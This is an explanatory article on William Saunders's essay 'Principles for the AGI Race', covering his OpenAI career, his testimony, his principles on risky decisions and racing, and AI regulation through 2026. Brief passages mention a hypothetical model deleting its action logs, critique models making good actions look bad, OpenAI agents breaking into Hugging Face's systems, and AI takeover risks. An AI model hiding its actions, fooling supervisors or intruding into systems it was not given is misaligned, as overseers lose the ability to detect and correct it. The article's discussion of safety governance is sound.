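# William Saunders's "Principles for the AGI Race"

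## Who William Saunders is and why he wrote the post

*Principles for the AGI Race* is an essay by William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, on how AI companies and their staff should act while they build a technology that could endanger everyone. He published it on 30 August 2024 in his newsletter and on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of risks from advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Saunders means AI roughly able to do most things a human can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build AGI. They are called frontier labs because they make the most capable AI models.

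Shortened, the eight principles are:

1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority you can for your decisions.
2. Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing.
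7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Principles 1 and 2 apply to what Saunders calls high-risk decisions, where there are reasonable arguments that one option carries some risk of disaster or worse, including human extinction. Principles 3 to 6 apply to racing, which means doing something otherwise harmful to others because it is better for the world if you win than if a rival does. He calls Principles 7 and 8 "meta principles".

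The post received 247 points from reader votes and 17 comments on LessWrong, according to Saunders's profile there (William_S). One reader was sad that there was not more discussion, and guessed that people who agreed had little to add and people who disagreed were not interested in engaging. Most objections were to the first two principles, and Saunders made concessions on both.

### Work at OpenAI

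Saunders has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and at Ought, a non-profit research lab, before joining OpenAI in 2021, according to METR's *William Saunders*. There he joined the Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its job was to find ways to control AI systems smarter than the people supervising them.

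Saunders first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI once they can no longer check its work unaided. He belonged to a group that used language models to write critiques of other models' output, to help human judges notice mistakes they might otherwise miss. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, he sketched how a model could learn to write such critiques. A person reads the model's critique of a proposed action and gives a reward of 1 if the critique leaves them unhappy with the likely outcome, and 0 otherwise. He noted that the model may learn to make good actions look bad, in which case researchers would need something further, such as a debate between models.

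From there he moved to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He developed an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method in which a language model writes explanations of the features inside language models. Features are internal patterns that respond to particular things in a text. He then managed a team of four, whose work led to an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. Much of this research starts from the worry that a clever system could fool its supervisor. In the post, Saunders applies the same worry to the people who run the labs and to himself.

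Saunders told TIME in June 2024 that when he joined OpenAI, he hoped to find a company grappling with who would hold power in a society where machines could do people's jobs. In his view, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, those questions came second to the next product. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that he said on a podcast that he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI".

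Saunders writes in the post that he proposed ideas to those in power and felt that they ignored him. While OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for grading dangerous capabilities, a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system in the most dangerous grade. He began to form his principles at that time. Then in November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Saunders lost trust both in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of the company's leaders. He resigned on 15 February 2024.

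### The exit agreements

Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. Gizmodo's *William Saunders* said only that it was "unclear why exactly he resigned". The contract that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign changed his mind about leaving quietly.

OpenAI employees held equity in the company, which "vested" once they had earned it. When they left, they received an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which banned them for life from criticising the company, even if the criticism was true and revealed nothing confidential. Merely acknowledging the agreement breached it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The news site Vox disclosed these terms in May 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. Saunders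 had signed to keep the right to sell his equity. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, although he believed he was giving up millions.

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the threat should never have been in any document (IT Brew, 2024). He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," according to the full message in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Within days, Vox had obtained leaked papers showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms, according to Gizmodo. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his excuse weak.

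OpenAI told Press Herald (2024) that in May it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. In July whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that the company's agreements could illegally penalise staff who took concerns to federal officials. Senator Grassley also wrote to OpenAI with questions. According to the legal research institute LawAI, the affair helped to produce a bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

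Saunders writes that the agreements "broke my trust completely", for reasons beyond his own money. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group whose members advised the chief executive on whether a system was safe enough to deploy. The company could have fired a member who dissented and then used their equity to pressure them into silence, and neither the public nor the government would have learned of the dispute. Saunders names no case of this happening, but his complaint was that an outsider would have had trouble finding out if it had.

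From then on he spoke in public. He gave TIME an interview although he thought he might lose the equity for it, despite OpenAI's assurances. He also signed the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). He also showed a draft of the post to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that the draft had nine principles, one more than Saunders published.

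### Testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, less than three weeks after the post, Saunders appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. In his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) he used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and said it was plausible that someone could build such a system "in as little as three years". Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. Saunders had trained for years for the same competition at school, and o1's result was better than his own.

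Toner told the same hearing that many people at the companies thought they might reach AGI in ten or twenty years, and that some thought one to three (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Marcus did not expect it within a few years. The three years in Saunders's estimate end in September 2027. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though no public system yet meets the definition he used. His judgement that this timeline was plausible has held up well.

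Saunders's most concrete charge in his testimony was that, for long periods, vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not report any theft. He also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing. This mattered more as models improved. o1 could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and a developer who tested carelessly might miss such an ability. He added that the Superalignment team no longer existed because its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

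He asked Congress to give whistleblowers legal protection and a clear point of contact in government. He also wanted rules requiring outside parties to test AI systems before and after deployment and to share the results. He thought an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, both part of a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had drafted, would be important steps.

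OpenAI's known responses to such charges date from before the hearing. After an anonymous source told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed its safety tests, a spokesperson said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been "stressful for our teams", according to an account carried by CapEdge. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to senators about its new safety and security committee. NDTV quoted Altman repeating a promise of at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the company and saying that OpenAI was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. None of these responses addresses the security gaps, and the company-wide figure does not show how much computing the Superalignment team received. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, and that he doubted the company would be ready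 in time.

He went on to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. METR listed him as a member of its technical staff in April 2025, and he had left by June 2026. Also in April 2025, he and eleven other former OpenAI employees sought to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Firstpost, *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*, 2025). In their brief, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). The judge declined to admit the brief, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court. Little about his work since then is public.

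### Rules or case-by-case judgement

While he was at OpenAI, Saunders sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to prevent a world in which Hitler could threaten everyone with one. He would then have watched the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing he bore a small share of the responsibility. He likes to think he would have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, or signed Leo Szilárd's petition against using the bomb without first offering Japan terms, but he admits he does not know. So he asks what could have guided that physicist well even if he was biased, swayed by the people around him, misinformed or manipulated.

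Saunders gives two reasons for caution about act consequentialism, which means choosing, case by case, the action you expect to have the best results. First, it works only as well as the chooser's motives and picture of the world, and either may be bad. Second, a terrible choice can have a plausible argument behind it, so finding such an argument is weak evidence that you are right. There were plausible consequentialist cases both for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the bombs on Japan. Each was defended as a lesser horror that would prevent a greater one. Saunders mocked this kind of reasoning in a comment elsewhere, with examples including an enemy who "totally" has weapons of mass destruction and "napkin math" about a rival's robot army.

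The third premise is that people can pick rules in advance that work well in many possible worlds, including those where they are wrong. Principle 4, on accurate intelligence, is an example. A physicist who was sure that Germany was close to a bomb and a colleague who doubted it could both have agreed to find out. If the first physicist was right, he would have lost little by checking, and if he was wrong, he would have found out. Saunders then goes from asking "what should I do?" to asking which rules would be good for people in a similar situation to adopt. This is close to rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules that would have the best results if people in similar situations followed them.

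His last premise is that when a failure would be unrecoverable, the harms of action deserve more fear than the harms of inaction. This is easy to defend when waiting keeps the choice open, because a company that holds back a model today can still release it next year, while nobody can undo an extinction. It is harder to apply when waiting could also do unrecoverable harm. The physicist joined for exactly that reason, since a world in which only Hitler had the bomb might also have been beyond repair. The premise can put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, but it cannot settle a case where both acting and waiting could lead to catastrophe.

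The comparison also benefits from hindsight. Germany did not get the bomb, so rules that tell a physicist to check and be ready to stop look wise. If the German programme had been ahead, some of those rules might have looked like delay. Saunders wants principles that work in a variety of worlds, but the historical example he describes at most length is one in which caution would have turned out well.

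One commenter on the post liked the principles, especially numbers 3 to 7, but thought they were just act consequentialism with enough humility. The commenter argued that people are bad at reaching correct conclusions about unfamiliar and complex problems, and that even those who study AI alignment full time have not agreed on how to handle AGI. Anyone who feels sure enough to decide alone is therefore very probably overconfident, and a sensible act consequentialist would look for more views and better evidence anyway.

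Act and rule consequentialism recommend the same choice in most decisions. They differ when someone has allowed for his own fallibility and still concludes that breaking the rule would be best. An act consequentialist should then break it, while a rule consequentialist keeps it, which critics have long found perverse because the point of the rule was good results. The best reply on Saunders's behalf is that the person cannot reliably tell when he is in the exceptional case. If colleagues have misled him about how dangerous a model is, they may well have misled him about how far to trust his own judgement, and then he will allow too little for his own fallibility. Faced with the executive's question about deploying a system in the most dangerous grade, an honest act consequentialist has to answer that he can imagine wanting to. A defender of rules can give the same answer and still want the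 company to bind itself beforehand, because a company that has fooled itself will also believe that it has found the exception.

A rule consequentialist also considers the other people who face the same choice. Several labs might each conclude, after modest reflection, that they are the responsible one and should press on, so a rule for all of them has to be judged by their combined effect. But the benefit depends on the others complying, and a lab or an employee who follows the rule alone may achieve nothing. Saunders conceded something close to this in the comments, where he wrote that acting on principle depends on practical matters such as whether there are better alternatives if you leave and how much power you really have. He would not fault someone who thought it through and decided there was no real way to do anything, though he found it "somewhat blameworthy" not to think about the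 question at all. This brings him much closer to the commenter's view, because it means using rules to decide what is wrong and case-by-case judgement to decide when to act on it.

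## Decisions that put others at risk: authority and evidence

Saunders's main example of a high-risk decision is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Some Manhattan Project scientists had worried that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nuclei nearby, until the reaction had spread around the Earth. Nobody could check this safely by experiment, because that would have required exploding a bomb.

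The scientists instead compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons radiate it away. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of them concluded that the losses always exceed the gains. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately assumed the worst. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

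Saunders writes that the calculations showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that the test would not ignite the air, and that he could have accepted the test on that evidence. A reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum corrected him: Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the work up to the day of the test, which they would not have done if they had been satisfied with it. The correction is important because a calculation can be wrong. If a physicist thought there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the calculation, and a 10% chance that the air would ignite if there was one, the total risk would be 1 in 1,000, even though the calculated risk was zero.

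Saunders is unsure what probability of doom would have been too high, but thinks 1 in 1,000 probably would have been. Among eight billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. He predicts that AI companies will face many such decisions as their systems improve, "each time rolling the dice" on whether the latest system has become dangerous. A hundred independent risks of 1 in 1,000 give almost a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

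### Who gets to decide

The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress. Saunders accepts that secrecy is sometimes legitimate, but he wants an extremely high bar for hiding a project from the legislature. If there was serious doubt about whether Congress would approve, he thinks that was a reason to tell Congress about the project.

Under Principle 1, the people making a high-risk decision should involve as many others as circumstances allow. When the risk is global, they should include people in other countries. Ideally they should also find out what the public thinks, since a government may not represent its citizens on a question they have never debated. They can stop when involving more people would take too much time, tip off an enemy or add no legitimacy. Saunders asks that concerns about leaks be based on a specific threat identified by current intelligence, rather than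 a general fear. He adds that people can ask about hypothetical cases in advance. For example, a lab could ask a panel of outsiders whether it should release a model that can help build a biological weapon but refuses 99% of such requests. If it asked long before it had such a model, it would reveal nothing secret.

Saunders argues that these decisions should at least involve people who have no conflict of interest, and not be left to those with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also distrusts the judgement of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about its dangers at the same time. That description covers safety researchers at AI labs, and Saunders used to be one.

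Raemon, a commenter on LessWrong, wanted the principle to be true but doubted it, and quoted an essay by Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Habryka argues that the larger the audience you answer to, the simpler the principles it can hold you to. When an organisation tries to answer to "the public", somebody misreads its statements, so it says less, which causes more misunderstanding. Eventually it speaks only through a public relations department, which has little interest in telling outsiders the truth. But a group that is too small or like-minded may fail to notice when you break your word. Habryka recommends a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a non-profit board, who examine your conduct closely in view of a wider audience.

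This is a good objection to the word "broad", but it doesn't refute Saunders's minimum, because an auditor is useful only without a conflict of interest. Habryka's remedy also has a weakness, since overseers need enough power to enforce their decisions, and OpenAI's non-profit board could not enforce its dismissal of Altman.

Another commenter would have emphasised informing people over seeking their authority. The commenter expects natural mechanisms to prevent huge problems if the public knows how capable the models are, how a company decides whether one is safe, and what that process found. This approach avoids having to choose who should hold a veto, but it works only if somebody can act on the information and it arrives before an irreversible release.

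Saunders replied to Raemon that this part of the post was "pretty under-defined" and that he had perhaps been too idealistic. He still thought it fair to ask whether a company was trying at all to answer to more people. Asking this can help identify a company that makes no effort, but it doesn't help a willing company decide how far to go.

### What counts as overwhelming evidence

To meet Principle 2's demand for overwhelming evidence of net benefit, Saunders wants a written case that counts the costs to the rest of society and examines risks and benefits with similar rigour. The benefits should exceed the costs by a wide margin, and independent parties should review the case for bias. He ranks the possible evidence of safety from best to worst:

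1. A mathematical proof that the risk is impossible. Nobody can supply this for AI, because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically.
2. A solid theory that gives precise estimates of risk. Nuclear physics can offer this, but AI probably cannot.
3. A safety case, meaning a structured argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, which the scientific community broadly accepts and tests support.
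4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous capabilities and fail.
5. Proof that the system can be dangerous, where the developers understand why and can prevent all similar problems.
6. Proof that the system can be dangerous, where the developers have only stopped the specific behaviour.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers have found significant holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
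9. "Vibes": people have used the system a little and guess that it is fine.

Saunders calls the sixth kind "unacceptably perilous" when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose testers catch a model deleting the logs that record its actions, and its developers train it to stop. If the developers never learn why it deleted the logs, they can't tell whether it will hide its actions in some other way.

Ideally, Saunders would want a safety case showing that the risk was acceptably low however useful the system was. He fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to make one, so he expects to fall back on a safety-benefits analysis, which weighs the risks against the benefits to decide whether to deploy. The benefits can include using AI to reduce other risks. This kind of analysis makes it easier for a company to talk itself into a release, because it can offset a worrying test result by raising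 its estimate of the product's benefits. Saunders therefore wants the benefits to exceed the risks by a wide margin. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks would not justify taking them, while benefits ten times as large "maybe" could, provided you were confident of not making tenfold errors.

### The tenfold margin

One commenter thought that ten times was probably too high a ratio of benefits to harm, and wrote, "If responsible actors followed this policy, they likely wouldn't exist." As far as the commenter could tell, AI labs do not robustly protect their algorithmic secrets, so they already impose a large harm if a dangerous actor is likely to steal them. Few labs could show benefits ten times greater than that harm without spending a crippling amount on security. The commenter allowed that a rule could be crippling and still be good.

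In the commenter's other example, a US government project carries an 8% chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, and a Chinese project that takes almost no precautions carries a 50% chance. The estimates come from outsiders who have access to both projects and no conflict of interest. If the US project wholly replaced the Chinese one, the risk it removed would be 6.25 times the risk it imposed. That is less than the required tenfold margin, so the US project could not go ahead until it had cut its own risk to 5%. If it stood aside until then, the world would face the 50% risk in the meantime.

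This assumes that one project wholly replaces the other. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of a takeover is 1 − (0.92 × 0.50), or 54%, slightly higher than the 50% from the Chinese project alone. But the US project needs only about a 9% chance of stopping the Chinese one to break even, so the argument for proceeding can hold even if replacement is unlikely. Errors in the risk estimates are a bigger problem. If the US risk is two and a half times higher than estimated and the Chinese risk two and a half times lower, both are 20% and the US project has no advantage. Saunders meant his margin to allow for errors like these, and a project judging itself against a rival would be prone to underestimate its own risk and overestimate the rival's.

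Another commenter suggested dropping the number and asking how many people without conflicts of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how diverse they were and how much they agreed. If researchers around the world had read the public safety case and mostly thought the precautions sufficient, this commenter would be fairly happy to proceed, after at least trying for a deal with China. If only company staff and about ten advisers with security clearances had studied it, or if large and serious groups still objected, they would ask "are we the baddies?" The first commenter found this reasonable but warned that public debate is "sometimes very insane". The proposal makes Principle 2 depend on Principle 1, because people would judge the evidence partly by who had examined it.

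Saunders then gave up the tenfold margin as a rule for percentage points of extinction risk. He suggested he wanted something more like a "95% chance of being net-positive", allowing for the decision-maker's own bias. He remained suspicious of anyone who would ship a system when the benefits and risks exactly balanced.

The 95% standard is hard to reconcile with his remark about 1 in 1,000. If the remaining 5% is a chance of extinction, it is fifty times the risk he thought was probably too high for Trinity. If he meant 95% confidence that an action reduces the overall danger, the US project could meet the standard even with its 8% chance of takeover, which is eighty times the Trinity figure.

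The two standards are compatible only if they apply to different situations. Not testing the bomb carried no risk of igniting the atmosphere, so a strict ceiling made sense. In the commenter's example, every option carries a risk far above that ceiling, so decision-makers can only compare them. Saunders does not draw this distinction. A company that adopted it would have a strong motive to claim that waiting was deadly, so outsiders would need to check that claim as carefully as they check the model's safety.

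### The Preparedness Framework, then and now

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of 2023 graded models on cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The top grade, Critical, covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole, such as a model that could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement by doing AI research on its own. The draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system it knew was Critical. Saunders took the senior executive's question about deploying such a system to mean: wouldn't he want OpenAI to endanger the world if OpenAI thought it was right?

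Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing systems rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI did so, and he gives it some credit. But the chief executive kept the final say and could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and nobody outside the company had a clear role. This fell short of even the minimum in Principle 1.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. OpenAI said that a model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and that a model with Critical capability must also have them during development. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached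 a Critical threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

The executive's question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It had expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting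 its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

On 1 September, OpenAI graded a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released it with stronger safeguards. The commitment that Saunders and his colleagues won would also have allowed a release if safeguards had reduced the risk enough, so the dispute is over how far the risk must fall and who decides whether it has.

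Astra also exposes a gap in Saunders's ranking. Any test for dangerous capabilities will find them in Astra, and its hacking skill is not a fault whose root cause developers can remove. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a layered defence of sandboxes during research, close monitoring inside the company and protection against misuse after release. The ranking covers these measures only if they are part of a safety case that outside experts accept.

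In November 2026 OpenAI took a step towards getting that outside judgement by starting evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as independent. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce carry them out, under rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This comes closer to the independent review in Principle 2 than anything Saunders saw at the company, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions under the framework of April 2025.

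### SB 1047

When Saunders wrote the post, he knew of no law that would impede a company from releasing a Critical system. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the best attempt at a check he had seen. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety protocol and take "reasonable care", and it would have protected whistleblowers. Companies could still have taken risks with other people's lives, but outsiders would have known about those risks, and the state could have stepped in when a decision was clearly unreasonable.

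An early version of the bill also created a Frontier Model Division, a state body to advise California's attorney general. Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove it, objecting that its mandate was too vague and that, depending on its "opinions or political agenda", it might harm start-ups and independent developers or impede innovation. Saunders thought this went against Principle 1 because the division could have hired people who understood AI to represent the public in high-risk decisions. It would also have had no power to fine anyone. He admitted the division might have worked out badly, but thought Anthropic should have tried to improve or replace it.

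Anthropic's worry resembles Raemon's concern that a body that answers to a broad public may be confused or political. The worry is reasonable when a regulator has a vague mandate, and even an adviser without enforcement powers can sway an attorney general who has them. But a clearer mandate would have addressed the vagueness, and removing the division left the state with less expertise of its own.

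Saunders objected more strongly to Anthropic's defence of relying on liability alone. The company said this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". Saunders replied that others would be in peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated a risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone who sees no danger. He gave Anthropic some credit for re-evaluating the amended bill and finding that it "presents a feasible compliance burden".

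He was harsher on OpenAI, which opposed the bill and wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that AI companies, including OpenAI, had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments. The main difference was that the bill would make them show the public that they were keeping those commitments. They answered the warning that developers would leave California by saying that the bill covered anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. They also alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures. If so, a published protocol would not have been enough without someone to check that the company followed it.

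Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

### Who can check or block a release now

States have since passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois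 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws give outsiders much of the information that Saunders wanted from SB 1047, but none of them requires developers to get a state's permission before a release.

The federal government has so far relied on developers' cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 lets it vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). The detailed rules were ready by 1 August, though Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to do so. Confidential reviews partly meet Principle 1 because they involve officials who do not work for the company, but the public cannot judge the reviews without seeing the rules.

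On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

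Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under such an arrangement a company shares only what it wants to. They pointed out that OpenAI disclosed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Outside evaluators with good access can reduce how much goes undisclosed, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that withholds access.

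Congress is considering stronger measures. A House draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included provisions on transparency and independent verification. By 4 December, members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The three, none of which is law, are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the company's chief executive would no longer have the final say.

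## What counts as racing and when it is justified

When a company takes a risk with other people's lives, it can defend itself by pointing to a rival who would be more reckless. Saunders defines racing by that defence, not by speed. His definition has two competitors, Alice and Bob, and four steps:

1. Alice considers an action, X, which would be bad if you counted only its effects on everyone but her.
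2. X raises her chance of beating Bob, whether by reaching a fixed goal first or by gaining on him more generally.
3. She believes the world will be better off if she wins than if he does.
4. She decides that her better chance of winning outweighs the harm.

A lab that drops a month of safety tests to get ahead of a less careful competitor is racing, even if it is sure that the competitor will keep the same pace either way. So a lab can't show that it isn't racing by saying that it puts no pressure on anyone else.

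Saunders tells staff at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other Western labs that their employer is in a race if they think it would be better, all else being equal, for AGI to arrive more slowly so that people had time to understand it. Principles 3 to 6 are less useful to staff who disagree, though Saunders hopes they would still want rules for high-risk decisions. The principles do not forbid racing. One reader of the post liked that Saunders tells people who are going to do something dubious what they should at least do alongside it.

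### Weighing the gain against the harm

Saunders gives no formula, but Alice's argument amounts to an inequality. Racing makes the world safer only if:

(rise in her chance of winning) × (harm avoided if she wins rather than Bob) > (harm done by racing)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if Alice wins and 15% if Bob wins, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5%. If Alice races, her chance of winning rises by 10 points to 60%, and the overall risk falls to 12%. This half-point reduction is 10% of the 5-point difference between their risks. But if racing also adds 1 point of risk, perhaps because she has less time for testing, the overall risk is 13%, which is higher than if she had not raced. To break even, she would need a 20-point rise in her chance of winning, or a 10-point difference between her risk and Bob's.

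These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Alice can be wrong to race even if she is right about Bob. If Bob speeds up in response, the odds return to even and her half-point gain disappears. If his haste also adds a percentage point of risk, the total reaches 14.5%.

### Checking the race and knowing when to stop

Principle 4, on accurate intelligence, is a check on whether racing would raise the chance of winning. Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow", or hurrying because you assume the race is close. Had he worked on the Manhattan Project, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was unlikely to get the bomb. Joseph Rotblat resigned once that was clear. With no German bomb to beat, further work could not raise the chance of winning, so the original argument no longer supported it. Saunders thinks the Allies could possibly have found out sooner that Germany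 was unlikely to get the bomb.

In Saunders's view, the benchmark scores of released models showed in 2024 that the Western labs were fairly close. Such scores are a less reliable guide when labs keep stronger models to themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026, days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Saunders adds that a competitor close behind the leader may have got close by copying it, in which case the competitor may not be able to overtake.

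Saunders is stricter about China. He does not accept "maybe China could be scary" as a reason to race, nor a rough estimate of how fast China could build data centres. He wants the decision to involve people who track actual construction using the best public data or government intelligence, which he expects to take real effort. Counting data centres makes sense because they limit how much computing a country can use for training, though a count doesn't measure how well its researchers use them.

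Principle 5 concerns the second term, how much worse a rival's victory would be. Saunders thinks some Western labs would handle AGI more responsibly than others, but he is unsure by how much, and the difference could change. He fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but he is more afraid that both sides will escalate, come to depend on AI and cut corners on safety. Labs are also poor judges of this difference. If Alice and Bob each believe that the other's victory would be more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, and both may race.

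Since both terms can change, under Principle 3 a lab should have a written exit strategy, with conditions for stopping and a plan for doing so. One condition is a lead big enough that going faster is unnecessary. Another is a change in the lab or its adversary that makes the lab's own victory less valuable. It is better to write these conditions down early, because a lab that is ahead can easily decide that its lead is not quite big enough.

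### Alternatives to racing

In Principle 6, Saunders questions whether anyone needs to race at all. He wants governments and companies to try diplomacy even if they expect it to fail, because talks require little compared with a race and cannot succeed if nobody starts them. One commenter objected that every government with a big military will invest in AI weapons and that no international law could prevent it. That is a reason to doubt a ban on military AI, but a narrower deal, such as one on the most dangerous training runs, might still be possible.

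Saunders also suggests immigration as an alternative to racing. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because so many of the scientists capable of it preferred living there to living in Germany. Saunders wonders whether the country could have recruited them all and then not built the bomb. In the AI race with China, he considers fast-track immigration for researchers cheap and valuable, and says the US government is failing to provide it. It would slow China, but would reduce the danger only if the newcomers did not simply speed up American labs.

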